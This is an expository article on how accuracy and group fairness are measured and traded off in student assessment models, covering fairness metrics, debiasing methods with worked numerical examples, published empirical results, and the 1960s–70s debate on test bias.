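# Accuracy and group fairness in models that assess students

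## What student assessment models estimate and how group fairness is measured

Schools, universities and online learning platforms use statistical models to estimate what students know, score their essays and predict who will fail or drop out. Each model takes a record of a student's work and returns a number. These numbers often differ between groups. Pupils from poor families, for example, may receive lower estimates on average than pupils from rich ones. Part of the difference can come from bias in the data or the model, but part can be real, since children who get worse schooling often know less when they are tested. Researchers who study group fairness in education try to remove the bias and keep the real information, but it is not yet known how far this is possible or how it affects accuracy.

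A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender, family wealth or first language, that should not itself raise or lower an assessment. It is usually called a protected attribute where the law covers it. Diagnostic signal is information that bears on the skill or outcome being assessed. A proxy is a feature that is not a sensitive attribute but allows a model to infer one. One feature can be both signal and proxy. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, give the example of grades in Advanced Placement courses, the university-level classes that some American high schools offer. A good grade is evidence of readiness for college, but students whose schools don't offer these classes cannot earn one, and such schools are more common in low-income districts.

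### Four kinds of model

Cognitive diagnosis estimates a student's proficiency from answers to exercises. The input is a list of who answered which question and whether the answer was right. The output is a level of proficiency, either one overall figure or a separate one for each concept, such as fractions or linear functions. Teachers and platforms use it to find weak spots and to choose what a student should study next. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis*, trace the approach back to item response theory, which grew out of the work of Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch in the 1950s and 1960s. Its simplest version has one parameter per question:

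$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the student's proficiency and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. A student with θ = 1.2 has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, of correctly answering a question with b = 0.2. When proficiency equals difficulty, the probability is one half. In practice, the students' answers are known, and the computer searches for the values of θ and b that fit them best. Newer versions replace the fixed formula with a neural network that learns the relation from data. Some also use students' background information, which is one way a sensitive attribute can enter the model.

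Cognitive diagnosis treats proficiency as constant during a test. Knowledge tracing allows it to change, and predicts at each step in a sequence of answers whether the student's next answer will be right. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that adaptive learning systems use these predictions directly to decide which skills a student practises, when practice stops and which skills a teacher's dashboard shows as mastered. Errors are hard to notice because a student whom the system underestimates just gets more exercises of the wrong kind.

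Automated essay scoring systems assign essays a score on the scale that human raters use, often 1 to 6. Early systems fed hand-chosen features of the essay into a regression. Later ones fine-tune a neural language model on human-scored essays, or prompt a large language model for a score with few or no examples. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) reports that examination bodies often use these systems alongside human raters, either as one of two raters or to check a human score. Other systems give students immediate feedback.

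The remaining kind of model predicts a student's grade or chance of dropping out. It can use school records, earlier marks or online activity. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) studied models that used clicks, assignments and forum posts from the first three weeks of an open online course to predict whether a student would still be there in the final week. Colleges use such predictions to offer help early, and could use similar ones in admissions, where a low prediction directly harms a student.

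Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* that research on trust in these systems is still scattered across separate tasks. Accuracy measures also differ between tasks.

### Measures of accuracy

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of predictions that are correct. It is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the Open University records that Dang and colleagues used, 95.9 percent of assessment submissions reach the official pass mark, so a model that always predicted a pass would be 95.9 percent accurate but would identify none of the failing submissions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and its accuracy on failures, would be 50 percent. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) reports both measures for this reason. On one of its datasets, AdaFair,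 a classifier designed for fairness, had the best fairness values but clearly lower balanced accuracy than the other models.

Most models produce a probability, which counts as a positive prediction if it is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model labels positive) and the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that it labels positive). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

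Essay scores are ordered grades, so researchers mostly report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement with human raters beyond what chance would produce. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (2026) sets out the formula:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

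O is the number of times a human score of i was paired with a machine score of j, E is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible grades. On a six-point scale, if the human score is 6, a machine score of 5 has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, while a machine score of 1 has the maximum weight of 1. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows the convention that values from 0.6 to 0.8 count as substantial agreement and values of 0.8 and up as almost perfect.

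QWK can mislead when used to compare groups, because it depends on how much essay quality varies within each group. Human raters make errors, so even a model that predicted every essay's true quality perfectly would not match their scores exactly. Uto shows that the highest reachable QWK is roughly the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variance that reflects true quality. If the raters' error variance is 0.2 in both groups, but true quality has a variance of 1.0 in one and 0.5 in the other, the highest reachable QWKs are about 0.91 and 0.85. A perfect model would then show a gap of nearly 0.07 between the groups only because one group's essays are more similar in quality.

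### Five measures of fairness and one invented school

Suppose a school uses a model to predict each of 200 students' probability of passing a final exam, and offers an advanced course to everyone whose predicted probability is at least 0.5. Half the students belong to group A and half to group B, and the model outputs only three different probabilities.

| Predicted probability | Group A: students | Group A: passed | Group B: students | Group B: passed |
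|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 50 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B. The model classifies 156 of the 200 students correctly, or 78 percent.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The school offers the course to 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, so the model does not meet this criterion. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that the criterion rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the table, a model that selected exactly the students who went on to pass would also select 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. The school could achieve parity by offering the course to ten more students in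 group B, but each would have a predicted probability of passing of 0.2, so eight of the ten would be expected to fail, and accuracy would drop from 78 to 75 percent.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternative criteria that a perfect predictor always meets. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. Of the 60 students who passed in group A, 48 received the offer; of the 50 who passed in group B, 40 did. Both rates are 0.80, so the model meets this criterion. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The model doesn't meet it, because students who failed received the offer more often in group A (12 of 40, or 0.30) than in group B (10 of 50, or 0.20).

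A model is calibrated by group if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies within each group. Of the students with a prediction of 0.8, 48 of 60 passed in group A and 40 of 50 in group B, which is 80 percent in both. The lower predictions also match, so the model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (rate of positive predictions) | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
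| Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Equalized odds (true and false positive rates) | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.20 | No |
| Calibration by group (pass rate among those given 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |

So the same model, on the same students, is fair by two standards and unfair by two others. Which standard matters depends on what the school does with the prediction. Kizilcec and Lee explain that in dropout prediction, a false positive may lead an instructor to expect less of a student who was doing well, while a missed case leaves a struggling student without help. They also show that an equal hit rate, meaning that the same share of flagged students drop out in each group, guarantees little by itself. If 25 percent of men and 50 percent of women drop out, a system could flag every man and a few women chosen so that only a quarter of them drop out. The hit rate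 would be 25 percent for both sexes, but most of the women at risk would get no help.

Calibration and equal error rates cannot in general hold together when base rates differ, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants, writes the relation in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}$$

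FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the invented school, those rates are 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 and 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a general version of this result for probability scores. The only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

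### ABROCA and chance

All the error-rate measures above depend on the threshold, and a college may use one threshold for a reminder e-mail and another for an hour with an adviser. Gardner and colleagues therefore introduced ABROCA, the area between the ROC curves of two groups, which covers every threshold. The difference between the groups' AUCs is simpler to calculate, but it understates the gap when the curves cross, because an advantage for one group at some thresholds cancels an advantage for the other group elsewhere. In the invented school, where the curves cross, the AUC is 0.767 in group A and 0.800 in group B, a difference of 0.033, while the area between the curves is 0.052.

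A poor model can have a low ABROCA, since random guessing ranks students equally badly in every group. Gardner and colleagues compared five dropout models on 44 online courses, with students' gender inferred from their names. The model with the lowest average ABROCA, 0.018, had an average AUC of 0.558, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance. The model with the highest AUC (0.715) had an ABROCA of 0.028, lower than the 0.035 of a neural network with an AUC of 0.653. In this comparison, at least, greater accuracy did not always mean less fairness.

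Chance also inflates ABROCA. Because it is an absolute area, random variation in the two curves adds to it and never subtracts. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups for which the model was equally good, with a true AUC of 0.8 in each. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. At 100 students, the range containing 95 percent of the simulated values began at 0.03, so a researcher could have confidently reported a bias that did not exist. The inflation was worse when one group was much smaller or one outcome much rarer, and dropout studies often have both problems. By this standard, the ABROCA of 0.052 at the invented school, which has 200 students, is not evidence of bias.

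To remedy this, Borchers (2025) proposes a significance test in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. The test shuffles the group labels many times, recomputes ABROCA after each shuffle and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. This limits false positives, but the test can still miss real differences. With 1,000 balanced test cases, it reached the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only when the true AUCs were at least 0.1 apart. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were too few. Many published findings of "no bias" in education use samples of that size or smaller, so they warrant about as much suspicion as findings of bias.

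### Where a gap between groups comes from

A gap in scores can reflect a real difference in attainment. In the British mathematics data that Dang and colleagues studied, pupils recorded as financially disadvantaged answered 52.9 percent of questions correctly, while other pupils answered 60.0 percent correctly. Any accurate model will predict fewer correct answers for the disadvantaged pupils. In the study's knowledge tracing models, the share of answers predicted to be correct was 11.0 to 11.6 percentage points lower for these pupils. This is wider than the 7.1-point gap in the actual answers, but that alone does not prove bias, because converting probabilities into right-or-wrong predictions at a cutoff of 0.5 can widen a difference. If the disadvantaged pupils really have learned less, they need better teaching and more resources, and raising their estimates would hide that need.

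The test or label itself may be biased. Essay models learn from human scores and college models from grades, so if graders mark one group down for the same work, the model learns to do the same. *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that scoring systems tend to rate essays in African American Vernacular English below essays in standard American English, and classes this as measurement bias. Fixing the test or label can mean rescoring the essays, choosing another outcome to predict, or removing questions that are harder for one group than for equally able students in another (psychometricians call this differential item functioning). When accuracy is measured against biased labels, a model that reproduces the bias looks more accurate than one that does not, so a fall in measured accuracy after debiasing doesn't always mean the model got worse.

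The model may also predict less accurately for one group, even when the labels are sound. This can happen when the training data included few members of that group. Kizilcec and Lee cite evidence that dropout models trained mostly on men are less accurate for women. In the mathematics data, the AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 points lower for the disadvantaged pupils. The natural remedies are to collect more data from the group, use features that work better for it, or give its members more weight in training. Fairness penalties and adversarial training also change the model rather than the schooling or the labels.

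None of the five measures can identify which of these causes is responsible. Hardt and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every test that uses only predictions, recorded outcomes and group membership, because different causes can produce identical figures. In the invented school, the table would be the same whether group B had worse teachers or sat an examination whose questions favoured group A. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the table, such as a second test of the same skill or rescoring by examiners who do not know who wrote each answer.

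## How debiasing methods work and when they must cost accuracy

Debiasing methods change a model's training data, its training or its outputs to improve a chosen measure of group fairness. None of them can distinguish a gap caused by bias from one caused by worse schooling, so each can remove diagnostic signal along with the bias. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the inputs does little because other inputs still act as proxies for it.

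Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, sort debiasing methods by when they act relative to training. Reweighting acts before training, fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing during it, and group-specific thresholds after it. All four use the sensitive attribute at some point, but only thresholds need it for every new student.

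| Method | What it changes | Needs the attribute in training | Needs the attribute in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | How much each training example counts | Yes | No |
| Fairness penalty | The training loss | Yes | No |
| Adversarial debiasing | The internal representation | Yes | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | The cutoff for a decision | Only to choose the cutoffs | Yes |

### Reweighting

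Reweighting, which Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, credits to Kamiran and Calders, makes some training examples count more than others. Each student in group g with outcome y gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

P(g) is the share of students in the group, P(y) is the share with the outcome, and P(g,y) is the share with both. The numerator is what P(g,y) would be if group and outcome were unrelated. Combinations more common than that get a weight below 1, and rarer ones get a weight above 1. These are the weights for the invented school, where 60 of 100 students passed in group A and 50 of 100 in group B:

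| Group and outcome | Students | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, passed | 60 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.30 = 0.917 | 55 |
| A, failed | 40 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.20 = 1.125 | 45 |
| B, passed | 50 | 0.5 × 0.55 / 0.25 = 1.100 | 55 |
| B, failed | 50 | 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.25 = 0.900 | 45 |

Training then multiplies each student's contribution to the loss by the weight, as if 55 percent of both groups had passed.

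Reweighting does not guarantee equal predictions across groups. Suppose the school retrains a model whose only input is the student's band (0.8, 0.4 or 0.2). The weighted pass rates in the bands are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.21, so with a cutoff of 0.5 every student gets the same decision as before. Reweighting breaks the link between group and outcome, but group A still has more students in the top band. The method has more effect when the inputs include a close proxy for group, such as a postcode, because the weights stop the proxy from predicting the outcome merely by revealing the group.

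### Fairness penalties

A fairness penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}$$

L_task measures how badly the predictions fit the outcomes, and λ sets the weight given to the gap. For demographic parity, the gap is usually the absolute difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. For equal opportunity, the averages include only students with a positive outcome.

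Models train on small batches of examples. For each batch, the computer calculates every student's predicted probability, averages the probabilities within each group, and adds λ times the absolute difference between the averages to the task loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the total. The penalty uses probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decisions, so a penalty based on decisions would usually give no information about how to adjust the parameters.

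The invented school's model has a task loss of 0.52 (measured by cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities) and a gap of 0.10. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.56 and a gap of 0.02. With λ = 0.25, the totals are 0.545 and 0.565, so training favours the original model. With λ = 1, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so training favours the second. Developers must judge how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap, and in practice they try several values of λ.

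Estimates from a single batch are noisy. In batches of 64 students, half from each group, drawn from a large population like the invented school's, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.07, compared with a true difference of 0.10. Taking the absolute value also means chance produces a positive gap even where none exists, as it does with ABROCA. These problems are worse for small groups, which may have no members in a batch. Larger batches, or batches with a fixed number of students from each group, reduce these problems.

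Groups with equal average predictions can also be selected at different rates. If half of group A have a predicted probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, the average is 0.5. If 80 percent of group B have 0.6 and the rest 0.1, the average is also 0.5. The penalty is zero, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects half of group A and 80 percent of group B. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare several penalties that avoid this problem by measuring either the distance between whole distributions, as their own penalty does, or the statistical dependence between predictions and the attribute.

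### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. An encoder h turns a student's record x into a list of numbers, the internal representation. A predictor c uses it to predict the outcome y, and a second model, the adversary a, uses it to predict the sensitive attribute z. The objective is

$$\min_{h,c}\ \max_{a}\ \; L_{\text{task}}(c(h(x)),\,y)\; -\; \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(a(h(x)),\,z)$$

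Training adjusts the adversary's parameters to reduce its loss, L_adv, which increases the whole expression. It adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce the expression, moving towards a representation from which the predictor still predicts well but the adversary predicts badly.

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes the usual way to train the encoder and the adversary in a single pass, which is to put a gradient-reversal layer between them. The layer leaves the representation unchanged when the model makes a prediction. When training works backwards from the losses to find how each parameter should change, the layer multiplies the adversary's signal by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The same error signal therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder in a way that makes the adversary's predictions worse.

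With λ at zero, the adversary has no effect on the encoder. Raising λ puts more emphasis on hiding the attribute, but with diminishing returns. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, tested this on 1994 US census data by predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Weight on the adversary (λ) | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
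|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Raising λ to 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. A high λ can also make training fail. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's tasks, the main predictor trained with λ = 5 never exceeded 50 percent accuracy, the level of random guessing.

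In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) adjust λ automatically. After each round of training, they divide the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher, then raise λ if the ratio is below a target and lower it if above. They tested this on applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine. On the larger set, of 26,243 applications, their best version was 82.5 percent accurate, with ratios above 0.99 for both low-income and first-generation students. Every model they compared it with was also debiased, so the experiment does not show how much debiasing reduced accuracy.

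### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest method keeps the model unchanged and uses a different cutoff for each group. The invented school could reach demographic parity by lowering the cutoff for group B. But it needs only ten more students, and all 50 below the current cutoff have the same predicted probability, so it would have to choose the ten at random. ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source package Fairlearn, also decides some cases at random. When Narla tested it, identical runs at first gave different results for this reason.

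Separate cutoffs for each group work with any model, including one bought from a vendor. However, Zhao and Gordon point out that the group attribute is often unavailable when a decision is due. Benítez-Peña and colleagues add that separate cutoffs can treat similar people differently. Two students with the same score may get different decisions about the course only because they belong to different groups.

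The cutoffs should also be chosen on data that wasn't used to train the model. Narla used the mathematics results of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), the gap in positive predictions rose from 0.235 to 0.363 after the adjustment. The forest fitted its training records perfectly, so cutoffs chosen on those records did not reduce the gap for new students. When Narla chose the cutoffs on held-out records instead, the gap fell to 0.007.

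### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Information about a protected attribute can remain in a model's representations even when an adversary predicts that attribute no better than guessing, as Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018. They trained a model to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages while an adversary predicted the author's race, which an earlier dataset had inferred from dialect and location. The data were balanced, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate, and the adversary ended at 49.0 percent. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its representations. It reached 56.0 percent on the same messages and 59.7 percent on messages that weren't used in the adversarial training.

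This is probably because the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, while the new classifier trains on a fixed one. The adversary had still removed some information about race, since without it a classifier could recover race with 64.5 percent accuracy. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ did not reliably help. Using five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy of recovering race to 54.8 percent, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task.

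Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several removal methods on language-model representations of short biographies and Twitter messages. Even after the best earlier method, new classifiers predicted gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method brought the classifiers they tried close to chance. When the task was to predict a person's profession from the biographies, this method lowered accuracy noticeably with an older language model but only mildly with a newer one that kept profession and gender more separate. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that classifiers trained afterwards may recover what an adversary missed.

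Chance-level prediction of a student's group may also be the wrong target. If wealthy students answer more questions correctly, their answers carry some information about wealth. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), someone who knows only the outcome can infer the attribute with an AUC of one half plus half the base-rate gap. In data from PISA 2015, the international test of 15-year-olds, poor students answered 47.36 percent of questions correctly and wealthy students 64.34 percent. The gap is about 0.170, so whether a single answer was right predicts wealth with an AUC of 0.585. A representation that predicted answers perfectly and contained nothing else would still predict wealth that well. Forcing the AUC down to 0.5 would remove some of the information that predicts answers.

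He and colleagues also prove that making the average representation the same for both groups overall conflicts with making it the same among students with the same outcome, though both goals are reasonable. Suppose one number in the representation averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, whatever the student's wealth. Its overall average is then 0.4736 for poor students and 0.6434 for wealthy ones. Making these averages equal requires either erasing the difference between correct and wrong answers or introducing a difference between poor and wealthy students with the same outcome. The researchers observed the second effect in photographs of faces and in chest X-rays, where an attribute that seemed gone overall was still detectable among cases with the same label.

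A more informative check, done separately for each outcome, is therefore to train several kinds of new classifiers on the frozen representation and test them on new students.

### A lower bound on error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon prove that demographic parity sets a minimum on a model's errors whenever base rates differ. If p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' base rates, any model that satisfies demographic parity has error rates for which

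$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\geq\; |p_0 - p_1|$$

The proof compares the share of a group's answers that are correct, p, with the share the model predicts are correct, q. The model must be wrong on at least a share |p − q| of the group's answers. Demographic parity means that q is the same in both groups. If p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' values of p, the model's error rates in the two groups therefore add up to at least |p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁| for any q.

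With the PISA rates, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.6434 − 0.4736, or about 0.170. For example, if the model labels the same share q = 55 percent of answers correct in each group, it must be wrong on at least 7.6 percent of the poor students' answers and 9.3 percent of the wealthy students'. For any value of q, at least one group has an error rate of 8.5 percent or more.

But models trained on these data are already wrong on about 27 percent of answers. If the rate is similar in both groups, the two error rates add up to about 0.54, more than three times the minimum. So the bound does not force any loss of accuracy, which helps explain why measured losses can be small. The bound would matter only for a model that was wrong on less than about 8.5 percent of answers in each group.

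Partial parity, which lets the model's rates of positive predictions differ between groups by some amount, lowers the minimum further by that amount. A permitted difference of 0.10 would reduce the PISA minimum to 0.070. The bound applies to every method, including adversarial debiasing, because a representation with the same distribution in both groups leads to the same rate of positive predictions in both. The bound also weights the groups equally, whatever their size. If one group makes up a tenth of students, most of the errors can fall on its members while overall accuracy hardly changes.

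Enforcing fairness can lower accuracy even when the error rates already sum to more than the base-rate gap, so that the bound does not bind. In the census data, the error rates summed to 0.275 without an adversary and the base-rate gap was 0.197, yet accuracy still fell with the adversary. In the invented school, the error rates sum to 0.44 and the base-rate gap is only 0.10, but demographic parity lowers accuracy by three points.

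How much accuracy is lost depends on which predictions have to change. If a well-calibrated model gives a student a probability p of passing, changing the decision from no to yes replaces an expected error of p with one of 1 − p, which adds 1 − 2p errors on average. At p = 0.2, as in the school example, that is 0.6 errors per student, so changing ten decisions adds six errors among 200 students. At p = 0.45, changing ten decisions would add only one error. Parity therefore reduces accuracy less when many students are close to the cutoff than when nearly all the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A well-calibrated model that is wrong on 27 percent of answers has many predicted probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1.

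### When fairness need not cost accuracy

A fairness requirement only rules out some models, so it cannot raise the highest accuracy possible on a given set of data. If the most accurate model breaks the requirement, any model that meets it will be less accurate. This argument applies only if the model is already as accurate as it can be, the test data represent the students it will be used on, and the labels are right. In education, these conditions often aren't met.

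The model may rely on a misleading shortcut, a pattern that holds in the training data but not where the model is used. Suppose a long teachers' strike causes many dropouts at one school in a poor district. A model trained on that year may learn to predict dropout for students from that district. Removing the influence of the postcode would improve its predictions for later years, though its accuracy would fall in a test on data from the strike year. Elazar and Goldberg created a similar shortcut on purpose by building Twitter data in which each sentiment came mostly from users of one race. Accuracy at predicting sentiment was 79.5 percent, compared with 67.4 percent on balanced data, and race became easier to recover from the representation. At least some of the 12-point difference probably came from race, and that part would disappear on data without the imbalance.

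If the labels are biased, measured accuracy can fall even when the model has improved. If graders in the invented school had wrongly failed ten students in group B, the true base rate would be 0.60 in both groups and the lower bound would fall to zero.

A perfect predictor meets some fairness criteria, including equalized odds, equal opportunity and accuracy parity. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recommends considering it because a perfect predictor meets it. With these criteria, a model can in principle become both fairer and more accurate until it makes no errors. However, an imperfect model may still have to lose accuracy to meet them. In the invented school, the true positive rate is 0.80 in both groups, but the false positive rate is 0.30 in group A and 0.20 in group B. With the existing predictions, the most accurate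 way to reach equalized odds is to raise group B's false positive rate to 0.30. The school would have to withdraw offers from one or two of group B's strongest students and make offers to six or seven of its weakest. Accuracy would fall from 78 to 75.5 percent, and nobody in group A would benefit. Getting better information about group A would be a far better remedy.

Finally, the loss of accuracy may be too small to detect. With 1,000 test students, an accuracy of 73 percent has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Comparing two models on the same students is more precise but can still miss a loss of half a point. When a study finds no significant loss, there may be none, or the test set may have been too small to detect it. The range of losses the study can rule out is therefore more useful than whether the loss was significant.

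### Measured costs

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) is the best-known evidence that the loss of accuracy can be negligible. It studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects, two of them in education. In El Salvador, where 15 to 29 percent of students failed to return to school each year, the Ministry of Education wanted to find those most likely to drop out. The model ranked about 300,000 students a year in the state of San Salvador and selected 10,000. The study measured fairness between students who were unusually old for their grade and all others. The second case used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers ask for donations for classroom supplies. The model selected 1,000 requests at risk of going unfunded, and the study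 compared schools with more and fewer poor pupils. The other two cases were housing inspections and mental health outreach to people who had been in jail.

The researchers chose group-specific thresholds that equalised recall (the true positive rate) while keeping the length of the list fixed. They set the thresholds on one period and tested them on a later one, as a ministry would have to. Without adjustment, recall differed greatly between groups, by as much as 250 percent in El Salvador. The thresholds greatly reduced these differences and changed precision, the share of selected cases that were truly at risk, by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

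This is strong evidence for programmes of this kind, partly because the thresholds were tested on later data, but it doesn't carry over to every use of a student model. The criterion was equal opportunity, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply. Rodolfa and colleagues also suggest that short lists help. Near the top of a ranking, true cases are common on both sides of the cutoff, so replacing a few students from one group with students from another changes precision very little. They expect larger losses of accuracy where a programme can reach more people, or where the data are much less predictive for one group. A knowledge tracing model makes a prediction about every answer, so it doesn't have the advantage of a short list.

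Narla reports much larger losses of accuracy. When models predicted which of 18,692 law students would pass the bar exam, thresholds reduced the racial gap in positive predictions from about 0.34 to 0.01. Accuracy fell by 14.8 percentage points for logistic regression and 15.9 for gradient boosting (a model built from many small decision trees), but by only 1.0 for a random forest. On the mathematics results, gradient boosting lost 7.6 points.

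These figures overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy. The original models used the default cutoff, while the adjusted ones used cutoffs chosen to maximise balanced accuracy. Most law students pass the bar exam, so a cutoff that gives equal importance to passes and failures lowers plain accuracy even without a fairness requirement. Narla acknowledges that the study did not separate this effect from that of the fairness requirement. The mathematics result also rests on very few students. The test set was a fifth of the 395 records, so 7.6 points is six students. The study also used demographic parity as its criterion, which is more demanding than equal recall when base rates differ. Narla's results therefore don't refute those of Rodolfa and colleagues, but they show that plain accuracy can fall sharply when a threshold tool maximises balanced accuracy under a fairness constraint.

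Fairness and accuracy can improve together when a model is far from its best. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined American property tax assessments using 26 million home sales. Assessors often have little information about each house, so their estimates fall too close to the local average, and owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. In simulations, adding more details about the properties made most models more accurate, and when accuracy improved, the tax almost always became fairer too. The study's fairness measure compares cheap and expensive homes rather than demographic groups, but a model that assesses students can make the same kind of error. With little data on each student, it will tend to place strong students from a low-scoring school too close to the school's average. More evidence about their own work would correct that without making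 the model less fair.

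## Selection tests, 1968–1976: which group differences belong in a score

Psychometricians, who design and study tests, argued over which group differences belong in a score decades before machine learning researchers did. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination in employment and in federally funded education, and Black applicants had lower average scores on common admission tests. In 1969 the new Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the definitions of bias and fairness proposed in these years, several of which machine learning researchers later rediscovered.

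### Equal prediction

The most influential definition of bias comes from Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966; journal version 1968), which calls a test biased for a group if its predictions of a later outcome, such as college grades, are consistently too high or too low for members of that group. To check this, a researcher fits a regression line, which predicts grades from test scores, in each group. If the same line fits both groups, a given score predicts the same grade in either group, and the test is unbiased by this definition.

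Cleary compared the SAT scores and college grades of Black and white students at three colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for the two groups did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by this definition it was slightly biased in their favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies also found overprediction.

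### A test that passes one definition and fails another

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet Cleary's definition and still shut out most of a group's capable applicants. Cole (1973), in *Bias in Selection*, worked through one of Thorndike's cases in numbers. A college has 100 places, 400 majority applicants and 100 minority applicants. Test scores average 0 in the majority and −1 in the minority, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The outcome, say first-year grades, also has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with the test is 0.5 within each group. One line predicts the outcome Y from the score X for everybody:

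$$\hat{Y} = 0.5\,X$$

An applicant with a score of 1 has a predicted outcome of 0.5 in either group, so the test passes Cleary's definition.

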